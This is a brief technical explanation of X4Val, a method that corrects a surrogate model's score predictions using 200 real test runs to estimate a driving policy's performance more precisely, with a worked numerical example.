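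*X4Val* (2026) trains a surrogate on test results from earlier versions of a driving policy, each tested in different scenarios. It then adapts the surrogate to the current version, which has only 200 test results. The surrogate can score many more scenarios without running the policy, and *X4Val* uses the 200 results to correct the surrogate's errors. Suppose the surrogate predicts an average score of 80 over thousands of scenarios and 82 over the 200 tested ones, where the policy actually averaged 79. The surrogate overestimates by 3 points on the tested scenarios, so the corrected estimate is 77.

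The surrogate's predictions had a correlation of about 0.83 with the real scores. With enough untested scenarios, a correction of this kind can remove up to 0.83², or 69%, of the variance, at which point 200 runs give as precise an estimate as about 640 uncorrected runs. The old results reduce the uncertainty of the new score but are not counted in it, so outdated predictions make the score less precise but should not make the new version look better or worse than it is.
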